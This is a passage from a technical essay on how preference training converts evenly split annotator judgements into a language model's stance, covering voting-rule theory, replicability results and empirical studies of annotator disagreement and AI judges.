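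Slocum and colleagues extend their formula to many answers by replacing p with the share of people who like an answer best. This assumes that pairwise choices and first choices all come from one set of scores (the Plackett–Luce model), which isn't true of these annotators. Putting their first choices into the extended formula would make the balanced answer extremely rare, but a reward model trained on their pairwise choices makes it the most common answer.

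The balanced answer's lead is also much safer than either partisan answer's. A panel of 400 would prefer the private insurance answer to the balanced one only about 2 percent of the time. An even split on an issue therefore need not make a model's behaviour unstable if the candidates include a balanced answer. That answer can't lose to either side as long as everyone ranks the opposing side's answer last, though it could if many annotators found it so evasive that they preferred an argument they disagreed with. When a user insists on a one-word choice, the balanced answer is unavailable, and the outcome again depends on the tiny gap between the other two.

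Halpern and colleagues mention an old criticism of the Borda count, that it favors bland answers. An answer that everyone finds tolerable can beat one that many people love and many others hate. That may be good for a question about health policy, but it seems less welcome for a poem request.

Developers who reduce each comparison to a majority verdict before training end up, perhaps unintentionally, with a different rule. Halpern and colleagues explain that this practice leads to Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many rivals they beat, however narrowly. Suppose answer X beats both Y and Z by 51-49, and Y beats Z by 90-10. X comes first under Copeland's rule, with two wins. Y comes first under the Borda count, because it wins 69.5 percent of its comparisons on average and X wins only 51 percent. A new panel could easily reverse the close vote between X and Y and so change the Copeland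 winner, but it would be very unlikely to change the Borda winner.

With only two candidates, using majority verdicts as labels amplifies the margin before β has any effect. A wins every comparison in the reward model's training data, and no finite gap between the two scores fits that data perfectly. The gap keeps growing until the developer stops training or something else limits it.

Developers could use other training objectives. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews objectives that directly approximate Copeland's rule, or the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise judgements. The paper describes the standard objective as a hidden ballot, because developers who choose it for statistical reasons also choose a voting rule.

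### Near-duplicate answers

The Borda score averages over rivals, so it depends on which rivals are present. Language models tend to produce the same few answers in many wordings, so the candidates may include five versions of one argument and only one of another.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard reward fitting is sensitive to such near-duplicates. Their proof uses three types of annotator and three answers, a, b and c. Answer a beats b 64-36, b beats c 64-36, and c beats a 55-45. Adding up each answer's win rates, with a comparison against itself counted as half a win, gives 1.59 for a, 1.50 for b and 1.41 for c. Adding an exact copy of c puts b ahead of a, 2.14 to 2.04, although no annotator has changed their mind. This happens because each copy of c adds 0.64 to b's total but only 0.45 to a's.

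On an evenly split issue, a much smaller imbalance is enough to flip the ranking. Suppose 51 percent prefer the private insurance answer to the government one. Against a balanced answer that takes neither side, the government answer wins 46.5 percent of comparisons and the private answer wins 45 percent. The private answer has the higher average win rate, 48 percent to 47.75. If the model then writes a second balanced answer that differs from the first only in wording, the private answer's average falls to 47 percent and the government answer's to 47.3, which puts the government answer ahead of the private one.

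Duplicates cause this harm only when no single set of scores can reproduce every pairwise share, which can easily happen when groups of annotators want different things. In the earlier example, where the balanced answer won both comparisons 55-45, a single set of scores does reproduce the shares, so duplicates do no harm.

Procaccia and colleagues also tried this with a neural network. They had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. In the original dataset, descriptions about romance earned the highest average reward. After the researchers added near-duplicates, descriptions about art did. The annotators were simulated and the descriptions fell into unusually distinct topics, so the experiment shows that the effect can occur, but not how common it is. Procaccia and colleagues call the frequency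 of near-duplicates in real training data an open question.

Their solution is to give less weight to answers that closely resemble other candidates. In the Paris experiment, this kept the average rewards roughly the same with and without the duplicates. But the developer has to decide which answers count as similar, which can be contentious on a political question. For example, a defence of private insurance based on personal choice and one based on waiting times could count as two arguments or as two versions of the same one.

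### Where the formula stops holding

The p^(1/β) result describes the best possible solution for one question considered in isolation. Real training departs from it in several ways.

The largest departure is probably that a reward model scores answers to every question with the same parameters, so comparisons on other subjects also affect its score for a defence of private insurance. Halpern and colleagues discuss a theorem showing that a reward model that computes scores as a weighted sum of an answer's features can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every annotator prefers the same one, because the weights that best fit the rest of the data may get that pair wrong. Later work extends the result to more complex models. The same kind of error can reverse a 51-49 majority, so on many evenly split issues the reward model's errors may determine which side the language model takes.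 A small β amplifies those errors just as it amplifies a real majority.

Developers also often stop training before the model reaches the optimum, to keep it from exploiting flaws in the reward model. This leaves the stance less extreme than the formula predicts. Xiao and colleagues point out that early stopping reduces the bias but can't remove it, because training still moves towards the same lopsided target.

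Several rounds of training can instead strengthen the lean. If each round uses the previous round's model as its reference model, the log-odds add up. With the same 51-49 preferences and β = 0.1, one complete round moves the stance to 60 percent and a second moves it to 69 percent, the same result as a single round at β = 0.05. A later round with other goals, such as teaching the model to avoid party politics, could cancel the lean or replace both answers with a refusal.

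Finally, β can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by ten, so two developers who both report a β of 0.1 may be amplifying majorities to very different degrees. Researchers have to measure how strongly a given pipeline amplifies majorities by training models on panels with a known split and checking the resulting stances.

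## Why any rule that must pick a side is unstable somewhere

Some rules for turning a panel's judgements into a stance are much less prone to these reversals than others. But any rule that always picks a side, and doesn't always pick the same one, is unstable at some support share.

### An exact tie

Suppose 50 of 100 annotators prefer answer A, which argues for private health insurance, and the other 50 prefer answer B. The developer wants a rule that always picks one of the two and is fair in two ways. It must treat annotators alike, so that only the number of people on each side matters. It must also treat the answers alike, so that if every annotator changed sides, the rule's pick would change too.

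No rule can always pick a side, treat both answers alike, and depend only on how many annotators chose each answer. Suppose 100 annotators split evenly between A and B, and the rule picks A. If all of them switch sides, the rule must now pick B, because it treats the answers alike. But it must also still pick A, because each answer still has 50 annotators. The same contradiction arises if the rule first picks B.

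Something other than the votes therefore has to settle a tie. In preference training, it could be the random seed or the reference model's existing lean. For example, if the reference model favors one answer 70-30 and the panel splits evenly, training leaves the model at 70-30, so the process does not treat the two answers equally.

Majority rule works for a panel with an odd number of members who all have a preference, because the panel cannot tie. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) outlines why no other fair rule works. Suppose the smaller side won a 51-50 vote. A fair rule would have to let that side win whichever answer it supported, so A would win with 50 votes and lose with 51. Gaining a supporter would make A lose, which no sensible rule should allow.

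In *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952), the economist and mathematician Kenneth May proved that if ties are allowed, simple majority is the only rule for two options that meets four conditions. It gives a tie when the numbers are equal. Hansen (2009), in lecture slides of the same title, lists the conditions and gives, for each one, a rule that breaks it but meets the other three.

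| Condition | What it requires | A rule that breaks only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive | Every set of votes gives exactly one result: A, B or a tie | Majority rule that adopts both options when the numbers are equal |
| Egalitarian | Only the numbers on each side matter | Majority rule that counts one person's vote twice |
| Neutral | If everyone changes sides, so does the result | A wins only with more than twice as many votes as B |
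| Positively responsive | If A is tied or ahead and someone moves towards A, A wins | An option wins only if everyone prefers it |

The proof starts from the argument about 50-50 panels. Equal numbers must give a tie, since either other result leads to a contradiction. If one undecided person then moves to A, positive responsiveness makes A the winner, and each further vote for A keeps it ahead. Neutrality gives the same result for B. (The theorem covers two options only; with three or more, majority preferences can run in a circle.)

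May's theorem does not give the developer a stable rule, because one of its four conditions, positive responsiveness, requires that a single vote can break a tie. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* describes a family of rules that give up this condition. Under these rules, two options count as tied unless some fixed proportion of voters, such as two-thirds, prefers one of them. The rules still treat all voters equally and all options equally, but one extra vote at 50-50 changes nothing.

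Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that a reward model scores every answer instead of choosing a winner, so a voting theorem's ban on ties has no clear equivalent in preference training. Two answers can have equal scores. The impossibility applies when something forces a single answer, such as a user who demands one word or an application that always gives the likeliest reply. Exact ties are also rare in large panels. Near-ties are the bigger problem and need a different argument.

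### The share at which the answer changes

Suppose a rule always answers A or B based on the exact share of the population that supports A. It gives B when support is 20 percent and A when support is 80 percent. Whatever it answers at 50 percent, either the range from 20 to 50 or the range from 50 to 80 has different answers at its two ends. We can split that range at its midpoint and again keep a half whose ends get different answers. After ten halvings, the range is less than 0.06 percentage points wide, and its ends still get opposite answers. Continuing the process closes in on a single share, and arbitrarily small changes in opinion around that share flip the answer.

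Any rule that uses both answers must switch from one to the other at some level of public support. If it treats the answers alike and switches only once, it switches at 50 percent, where evenly split issues are. A developer could move that point, for instance by having the model argue for a government system only if two-thirds of people prefer one. Evenly split issues would then be stable, but issues that split 67-33 would be unstable. One side would also need much less support than the other, and somebody would have to decide which side got that advantage.

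### Two panels at the halfway point

A real developer sees only a sample. If each of n annotators independently prefers A with probability p, the chance that the rule picks A is

g(p) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ a(k)

The sum runs over every possible number k of annotators who choose A. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k annotators out of n, and a(k) is the chance that the rule picks A when k of them do. If the rule involves no chance, a(k) is always 0 or 1.

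The function g(p) is a polynomial in p, so it has no jumps, however abruptly a(k) changes. A reasonable rule picks B when nobody prefers A and picks A when everybody does, so g rises from 0 to 1 and must equal one half at some share p. At that share, each panel leads to A with probability ½, so two independent panels disagree with probability 2 × ½ × ½ = ½.

Hiring more annotators narrows the trouble spot without lowering its peak. With majority rule and panels of 2,500, two panels disagree more than 10 percent of the time when support is within 1.6 points of an even split. With panels of 250,000, the range shrinks to 0.16 points either side, but at 50 percent the panels still disagree half the time. A cleverer formula would not help. It follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result about statistical tests, that a simple cut-off gives the least disagreement at every share, among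 rules with the same panel size and the same halfway point. (This assumes that the two panels share no random draws.)

The argument also covers the complications of real training. Hopkins and Moran (2025) observe in *The Role of Randomness in Stability* that the same limit applies to most natural problems, those where one population can change gradually into another that needs a different answer. For example, a large annotator pool that firmly supports A can change, one member at a time, into one that firmly supports B. If the pipeline produces a model on A's side at the start and on B's side at the end, somewhere in between it produces each about half the time. This holds for any reward model and any penalty strength, as long as each run uses its own random seed.

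### Global stability and list replicability

Learning theory, the mathematical study of what an algorithm can infer from samples, has measures for this kind of repeatability. *Replicability and Stability in Learning* (Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff, 2023) calls an algorithm ρ-globally stable if, for every population, it gives some single output with probability at least ρ on a fresh sample. For a rule that uses both sides, ρ can't exceed one half, because at its halfway point the rule is equally likely to pick either side. Hopkins and Moran report that the same cap applies to every non-trivial statistical task.

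Repeating the procedure and taking the most common result does not generally overcome such limits. Chase and colleagues show that for some learning tasks, an algorithm can produce the same output 1 percent of the time but no more often. They also relate global stability to list replicability. An algorithm is list replicable with list size L if its output nearly always comes from a list of L acceptable outputs that depends on the population but not on the sample. They prove that the best possible global stability is always either zero or one divided by the smallest possible list size, so a best possible stability of one half corresponds to a list of two.

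A guarantee that a model's answer will come from a list of two becomes useful once the model can say more than A or B, because the two listed answers can then be similar, which is much less troubling than if they were opposites. When A and B are the only possible answers, the guarantee seems to rule nothing out.

Even a numerical answer can't be perfectly repeatable, as Dixon, Pavan and colleagues (2023) show in *List and Certificate Complexities in Replicable Learning*. Their proof concerns the bias of a coin, but it works equally well for a support share. Suppose a developer using panels of 2,500 people wants an estimate within 5 points of the truth, and wants each population to have one particular number that at least two-thirds of its panels produce. Suppose also that populations are lined up from 40 to 60 percent support in 5,000 equal steps. Between one population and the next, the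 chance of any given result differs by at most 10 percentage points. One population's number must therefore come up at least 57 percent of the time for its neighbour, whose own number comes up at least 67 percent of the time. Those shares add up to more than 100 percent, so the two numbers must be the same. Repeating this argument across all 5,000 steps gives the populations with 40 and 60 percent support the same estimate, which is at least 10 points wrong for one of them.

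However, a developer can nearly always limit the answer to two numbers by estimating the share closely and rounding it to the nearest multiple of some step. If the step is 10 points, panels of 2,500 from a population at 52 percent nearly always give 50. At 55 percent, some panels give 50, others give 60, and almost none give anything else.

If a developer estimates shares on ten issues at once and all ten sit on a rounding boundary, rounding each one separately could produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different sets of results. Dixon and colleagues reduced the number of possible sets to d + 1 for d issues, or 11 for ten issues, and proved that it can't be reduced to d or fewer.

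In *The Price of List Replicability* (November 2026), Chen, Bastan and colleagues worked out how many judgements this requires. Ordinary estimation of d shares needs a number of judgements proportional to d/ε², where ε is the permitted error. Keeping the list to d + 1 entries needs about d²/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. For ten issues, that is roughly ten times as many judgements as ordinary estimation needs. Allowing a longer list reduces the number only slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the list's length.

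Their method adds the same random shift to every estimate before rounding down. As the shift grows from zero to one step, each of the ten estimates crosses a rounding boundary at most once, so there are at most 11 possible sets of results. Chase and colleagues note that an outsider could test this kind of guarantee by checking whether the outputs come from a published list.

### Three ways to soften the jump

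A developer can avoid the halfway problem by not requiring the rule to pick a side, or by having the two panels share a random draw. On an evenly split issue, the result from a panel of 2,500 people has a standard error of one percentage point. The table shows the chance that two such panels lead to different outcomes.

| Support for A | Majority rule | Abstain from 47% to 53% | Shared threshold, 45% to 55% | Private thresholds, 45% to 55% |
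|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.5% | 11% | 50% |
| 51% | 27% | 4% | 11% | 48% |
| 52% | 4% | 27% | 11% | 42% |
| 53% | 0.3% | 50% | 11% | 32% |
| 55% | under 0.1% | 4% | 6% | 8% |

Suppose the model takes a side only when more than 53 percent of the panel supports it, and otherwise abstains. Two panels would then lead it to opposite sides only if one landed above 53 percent and the other below 47, which happens about four times in a million on an exactly even issue. But the rule creates two new edges, at 53 and 47 percent support. At 53 percent, two panels produce different outcomes half the time, with one leading the model to argue for private insurance and the other leading it to abstain. The same happens at 47 percent with B and abstention. The list of possible outcomes near each edge still has two entries, but A and B are never on the same list.

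Averaged over issues whose support shares are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, the band produces twice as many disagreements as majority rule because it has two edges instead of one. It therefore does better on average only if a switch between an answer and abstention is less than half as bad as a complete reversal. For issues very close to 50-50, the band is far better however bad such a switch is, but for issues near 53-47 it is worse unless the switch hardly matters.

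The model can instead give a graded answer, which changes in proportion to the share, for instance by reporting the percentage on each side. A small change in the share then never causes a large change in the answer. Two panels from an evenly divided population differ by 1.1 points on average, and by less than 2.8 points 95 percent of the time. The reported percentages will rarely match exactly, but a user who hears 51 percent learns much the same thing as one who hears 50.

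This works only if small changes in the share produce small changes in the stance. Ordinary preference training also produces a stance that varies continuously with the share, but with a penalty strength of 0.1 and an even reference model, a difference of 1.1 points between panels becomes about 11 points in the stance. Readers can also reintroduce the jump if they look only at which side is ahead, because they will then treat 51-49 and 49-51 as opposite verdicts.

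**A shared random threshold** still has the model take a definite side. The developer draws a number at random between 45 and 55 percent before looking at either panel's votes. The model takes side A if the panel's support for A is above that number, and side B otherwise. Both panels use the same number, so they lead the model to different sides only when it falls between their two results. On an evenly split issue, the results are 1.1 points apart on average and the threshold is drawn from a 10-point range, so this happens about 11 percent of the time.

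Randomness helps only if both panels share the same draw. If each panel has its own, two panels at 50 percent support again disagree half the time, and at 52 percent they disagree 42 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent under majority rule.

None of this contradicts the halfway argument. Once the developer has drawn a threshold of, say, 48.3 percent, panels from a population at 48.3 percent will disagree half the time. The draw only makes it unlikely that any particular issue sits near the threshold. Averaged over evenly spread support shares, two panels disagree as often as under majority rule, apart from rounding error, but the disagreement is spread across ten percentage points instead of about three.

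The drawback is that the model sides with the majority less often. When 52 percent of the population prefers A, the threshold lands too high about 30 percent of the time, and both panels then put the model on the minority's side. Majority rule with a panel of 2,500 would make that mistake about 2 percent of the time.

Sharing randomness has been standard in this field since Russell Impagliazzo and colleagues proposed it in 2022. They call a procedure replicable if it usually gives the same output on two different samples when its internal random draws are the same. *On the Structure of Replicable Hypothesis Testers* (Aamand, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a random threshold is, in effect, the only technique needed. Any procedure with two possible answers can be replaced by a new version that computes the original's chance of answering A on a given set of votes, then answers A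 if that chance exceeds a shared random number between 0 and 1. If the original's chances are 70 percent for one panel and 60 percent for another, the new version gives the panels different answers only when the random number falls between 0.6 and 0.7, which happens 10 percent of the time. The original must disagree at least that often, because it answers A ten percentage points more often for the first panel.

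Lower disagreement rates require much larger panels. The rate is about 0.56/(w√n), where n is the panel size and w is the width of the threshold's range as a fraction, so halving the rate takes four times as many people. Getting from 11 percent to 1 percent with the same range would take a panel of about 320,000. *Replicability in High Dimensional Statistics* (Hopkins, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 2024) shows that a flexible panel size reduces the average number of judgements needed. Most thresholds fall well away from the true share, so a small panel is usually enough, and the developer needs to recruit more people only when the result is close. The average number of judgements then grows in proportion to one over the disagreement rate rather than one over its square, apart from a logarithmic factor that Aamand and colleagues later removed.

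The amount of shared randomness can be tiny. Hopkins and Moran point out that most natural problems need at least one shared random bit, like a coin toss, to beat the one-half cap. On a question with two answers, one bit can be enough. If a single toss chose between thresholds of 47 and 53 percent, panels of 2,500 would disagree at most about 25 percent of the time, when opinion was at either threshold. With large enough panels, eight bits would reduce the worst case to 1 percent.

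In practice the shared draw can be a random seed that both runs use, as Karbasi, Yang and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Replicability in Reinforcement Learning*. The developer would have to commit to the seed before seeing any votes. Otherwise, it could choose one that produced the side it wanted. Chase and colleagues also point out that sharing a draw is difficult when the runs are far apart or nobody recorded it. Two rival companies that each drew their own threshold would be in the last column of the table.

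### What the proofs leave open

The proofs show that any such rule is unstable at some support share, but not that any real issue has that share. If shares were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, only about 3 percent of issues would fall in the range where panels of 2,500 disagree more than a tenth of the time under majority rule. Only data can show how real issues are distributed. Public controversies might cluster near 50-50, since lopsided questions tend to stop being controversial, or the issues users ask about might mostly have clear majorities.

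The proofs also do not show that stability is worth what must be given up for it. A model that always argues for private insurance, whatever anyone thinks, is stable. Aamand and colleagues note that the definition of replicability does not include accuracy, which has to be a separate requirement. May's condition of positive responsiveness works against stability, because it requires that every person's vote be able to make a difference. Someone who wants a model to follow public opinion therefore has a reason to accept some flips near an even split, while someone who thinks a model should not take a side because of a few votes has a reason to give up responsiveness, and with it the requirement that the model always pick a side.

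## What human feedback data show when the annotators change

Researchers can find out how much a verdict depends on the annotators by having different people judge the same pairs of answers. Few datasets allow this, because it requires several judgements of the same pair and a record of who made each one. In existing studies, changing the annotators reversed a fair number of individual verdicts, even where the overall results hardly changed.

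### Experts and crowdworkers on the same comparisons

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison. Jha kept the 2,885 comparisons on which the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other. On 9.2 percent of these, the experts picked one answer and the crowdworkers picked the other. On another 14.4 percent, one group preferred one answer and the other called a tie.

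The result was similar on MT-Bench, a set of test questions in subjects such as maths, reasoning and writing. The benchmark's authors and a group of recruited experts chose opposite winners in 8.5 percent of 246 comparisons.

Restricting the count to unanimous groups greatly affects the reversal rate. Across MultiPref, the two experts disagreed on 50.1 percent of comparisons, so about half have no expert majority until someone chooses a rule for breaking ties. Jha tried several rules. Counting every split group as a tie gives a reversal rate of 2.5 percent. Counting a split group as favoring answer A whenever one member chose A gives 29.8 percent, because many of the resulting "majorities" depend on a single vote and the tie-breaking rule. The 2.5 and 9.2 percent rates count the same roughly 265 reversals, but the first divides them by all 10,461 comparisons and the second by the 2,885 unanimous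 ones. Jha treats 9.2 percent as a floor, since people tend to agree on the easier comparisons.

Some of these reversals would happen even if experts and crowdworkers had identical tastes. Suppose that in each comparison, 82 percent of annotators preferred the same answer and nobody called a tie. If we drew two pairs of people from that single pool and kept only the comparisons where the two people in each pair agreed, the pairs would still contradict each other about 9 percent of the time. Jha's figure therefore combines the effect of changing the pool with the effect of drawing new people. Two annotators per pool are too few to separate these effects on any one comparison.

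### Why the model rankings stayed the same

Jha also ranked the six models by win rate, once with the experts' labels and once with the crowdworkers'. The two rankings were identical, as they were on MT-Bench.

Averages hide reversals in opposite directions because they cancel out. Suppose crowdworkers prefer model X to model Y in 600 of 1,000 comparisons, and experts reverse 92 of the 1,000 verdicts. If 48 of X's wins go to Y and 44 of Y's wins go to X, X still wins 596. Its win rate falls only from 60% to 59.6%, although the experts reversed nearly one verdict in ten.

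The cancellation in MultiPref was incomplete. Switching pools typically moved a model's win rate by 1.9 points. A rough calculation from the reversal rate suggests that chance alone would move it by about 1 point, so the two pools probably have somewhat different tastes. The ranking stayed the same partly by luck, since two of the six models were only 0.8 points apart and Jha puts the chance that they would swap places at 38 percent. With ten models spread evenly over the same range, a change of pool would alter the ranking 86 percent of the time, and with twenty it almost always would.

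A model's stance on health insurance is more like a single comparison than a ranking, because reversals on poetry prompts can't cancel a reversal on health insurance. Comparisons on related subjects might cancel it, since a reward model learns from all of them at once, but a pool of annotators with different political leanings overall would push most of them in the same direction as the reversal.

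In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about rankings. Their proposition is that if even one item's majority rests on a single vote, rankings based on random subsets of the annotators will on average agree less than perfectly with the full ranking. The argument starts with the decisive voter, whose removal can erase the majority. If seven annotators split 4-3, removing one at random produces a tie 57 percent of the time, and removing two reverses the majority 29 percent of the time.

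One changed verdict can change the ranking only if the models' scores are close enough, a condition that appears in the proof sketch but not in the proposition. Bonagiri and colleagues' results show why it is needed. In ConvAbuse, a dataset about abusive conversations with chatbots, annotators were unanimous on 78.4 percent of responses, and dropping annotators never changed the order of the two systems. On MT-Bench, they were unanimous on 16.6 percent, and rankings based on majority votes were the least stable of the three kinds of ranking tested.

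To fix this, they estimate how reliable each annotator is and give each answer partial credit, so that a nearly even vote no longer produces an all-or-nothing label. This made the MT-Bench rankings more stable. The method assumes that every answer has a correct grade, which annotators perceive with more or less error. That is sensible for a maths solution, but on health insurance the method would treat people who often side with the minority as poor judges.

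### Two votes out of 57,477

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by having users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that deleting two of 57,477 votes, or 0.003 percent, changed the top-ranked model from one version of GPT-4 to another.

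Huang and colleagues chose those two votes by estimating how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models. They then deleted the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking exactly. In both votes, the second-placed model had lost to a much weaker one, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Such losses lower a model's score far more than a loss to a close rival does.

Random deletion has a much smaller effect. When Huang and colleagues removed 1 percent of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, about 575 votes, the top model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. When they removed 0.1 percent at random, it stayed first 97 percent of the time. On the eight other datasets they tested, including basketball and tennis results, randomly deleting 1 percent never changed the leader.

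Neither test replicates hiring a new panel. Removing a random 1 percent of votes changes the gap between two models less than a tenth as much as collecting a completely new set would. If such a small change displaces the leader 23 percent of the time, the lead must be tiny compared with ordinary sampling error, and a new set of votes would probably reverse the top two nearly half the time. That rate is close to the one expected from the arithmetic of panels for an almost exact tie.

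On a single question with two answers, every vote counts the same, so the fewest deletions that could reverse the result roughly equal the margin. If a panel of 1,000 splits 510 to 490, someone would have to delete 21 votes for the leading answer, or 2.1 percent of the panel. A figure like 0.003 percent reflects a nearly tied pair of models and a scoring system that gives some votes unusual influence, so it doesn't show how easily a vote on a public issue would flip. It does show developers that a large dataset can still leave a close result undecided.

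### Annotators who contradict themselves

A panel's verdict can change even if its members stay the same. In a study in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers a second time after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68 percent of cases. The figure was 74 percent when they had first called one answer much better and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better. These last two figures are rough because so few people took part.

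If everybody on a large panel repeated their own answer only 68 percent of the time, asking the panel again would have the same effect as replacing 64 percent of its members. On an exactly even issue, the majority would flip about 38 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for an entirely new panel. (Some of the changed answers may have been moves to "about the same" rather than reversals, which would make 38 percent too high.)

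People may change their answers for different reasons. Ghafouri and colleagues separate genuine preferences from the non-attitudes and on-the-spot preferences described earlier. A genuine preference should survive a delay and a change of wording, and it should fit the person's other views. Their example of an on-the-spot preference is an annotator who rated a chatbot's noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 out of 100 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it looked balanced the first time and evasive the second. Another annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, and it is hard to see what opinion could explain those ratings.

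Both examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries rate their conversations with language models. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person had rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as showing no opinion, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as misreadings or similar errors, and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view. Because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases, we can't infer from these proportions how often ratings in general reflect no opinion. In the paper's main count, the same person gave clearly different scores to 20 percent of similar pairs in PRISM. In a broader count in the appendix, the figure is about 55 percent.

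Wording also affected ratings. In the *PluriHarms* dataset (2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests were on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. About 17 percent of the time, the same person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

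### When part of an even split has no opinion

Converse's surveys, described earlier, suggest that the same thing happens with political questions. Ghafouri and colleagues add that the distribution of answers can change dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option, which annotators comparing two answers often don't have.

Suppose 60 percent of a pool of annotators has no opinion on an issue and picks at random, while the other 40 percent divides 52.5 to 47.5 in favour of answer A. The random answers split evenly, so the whole pool divides 51 to 49, and the developer sees a margin of two points instead of the five among people with a view. To detect the smaller margin with the same confidence, the developer needs about six times as many annotators. A model that reported the result as 51-49 would also give users the false impression that everyone had taken a side.

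Removing annotators who seem unreliable can steady the result, but it can also change it. Ghafouri and colleagues divided the *PluriHarms* annotators into a more consistent half and a less consistent half, and repeatedly drew groups of five. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority judgement of whether a request was harmful for 18.6 percent of the 150 requests. But according to their appendix, using only the consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, or 11 percent, and using only the inconsistent half flipped 11 verdicts. The 18.6 percent figure seems to combine the two.

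The consistent half also rated requests 13 points more harmful on average, so removing the other half leaves only the stricter group. It isn't clear that the lenient group was unreliable. The inconsistency measure compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much they vary across random requests. Someone who carefully separates mild requests from dangerous ones within a theme would therefore look less consistent than someone who rates them all as very harmful.

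Other evidence suggests that annotators often disagree because they apply different standards. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, reanalysed HateXplain, a dataset in which three people labelled each social media post as hateful, offensive or normal and marked the words that justified their choice. The three disagreed on 48.7 percent of the training posts, where any majority was two to one. On posts where the dispute was only between "hateful" and "offensive", 58 percent of the pairs of annotators who chose different labels had marked words that overlapped by at least half, and some pairs had marked exactly the same words. Careless annotators would be unlikely to mark the same words so often.

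An even split on a public issue probably includes both people with settled views and people who are undecided. The large gap between Democrats and Republicans on health insurance implies that many people have a settled view, and a panel of committed partisans would repeat its answers much more often than 68 percent of the time. On a less familiar issue, such as how to regulate water rights, undecided people could easily outnumber those with settled views.

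### AI judges as an annotator pool

A language model that stands in for human annotators can judge thousands of pairs cheaply, but its verdicts have instabilities of their own.

Jha had three open-weight models judge 2,500 MultiPref comparisons each, showing every pair of answers in both orders. Swapping the order reversed the verdict on 45 percent of comparisons for one judge and about 24 percent for each of the other two. A developer who shows each pair in only one order would therefore get many labels that depend on which answer came first. The format of the reply mattered more in one test. When Jha asked a judge for a single digit instead of a short structured record, its verdict stayed the same on only 47 percent of 500 comparisons, and nearly all the switches between the two answers went from A to B.

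On comparisons where swapping the order did not change a judge's verdict, all three judges agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. If the two groups had the same preferences, the judges should agree with both about equally often, so this gap is further evidence that the groups differ. Jha first attributed the gap to noise in the labels, which predicted a larger gap for judges that were less sensitive to order. He withdrew that explanation because the least sensitive judges had the smallest gap. He now suspects that the judges learned crowdworkers' preferences during preference training, but he could not check the training data.

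Repeating the question can also change an AI judge's answer. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each, on 29 tasks. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that task. The median was only about 5 percent, but on eight of the 29 tasks each judge departed from its usual verdict more than a fifth of the time. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, so they are reasonably comparable to a close vote. The order of the answers varied randomly between trials, so some of the changes probably come from a preference for whichever answer appears first. Both judges are old models, and newer ones may well be more consistent.

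On average, a judge's majority verdict took 11 repetitions to match its verdict over all 50 trials 95 percent of the time. A developer can easily run that many, but extra repetitions only measure one judge's verdicts more precisely. The two judges in this study, both from the same company, agreed on just 76 percent of tasks. Similarly, asking one model about health insurance 1,000 times gives a precise measure of that model's answers, which may not resemble the public's.

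Rankings based on AI judgements aren't clearly more or less fragile than those based on human judgements. To change the top-ranked model on Chatbot Arena, Huang and colleagues needed to delete 9 of 49,938 AI judgements, compared with 2 of 57,477 human votes. On MT-Bench, the AI-judged ranking was easier to overturn than the human-judged one.

### Data for a direct test on contested questions

Most items in these studies are everyday chatbot answers, requests that might be harmful, or offensive posts, rather than evenly split public issues, and annotators clearly favored one side on many of them. The 9 percent reversal rate in MultiPref is therefore not an estimate for an evenly split issue like health insurance, where even two small panels from the same pool would disagree about half the time.

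A direct test needs many judgements of answers that take opposite sides on a contested question. Two popular datasets can't provide this test because PRISM has only one person judge each conversation and HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset from OpenAI, comes closer in subject matter. About 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four possible answers to contested prompts, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. The answers simulated different points of view. But only about 17 people ranked the answers to each prompt, so a support share near half has a standard error of 12 points. With so few people, a researcher can't distinguish an even split from a 60-40 majority.

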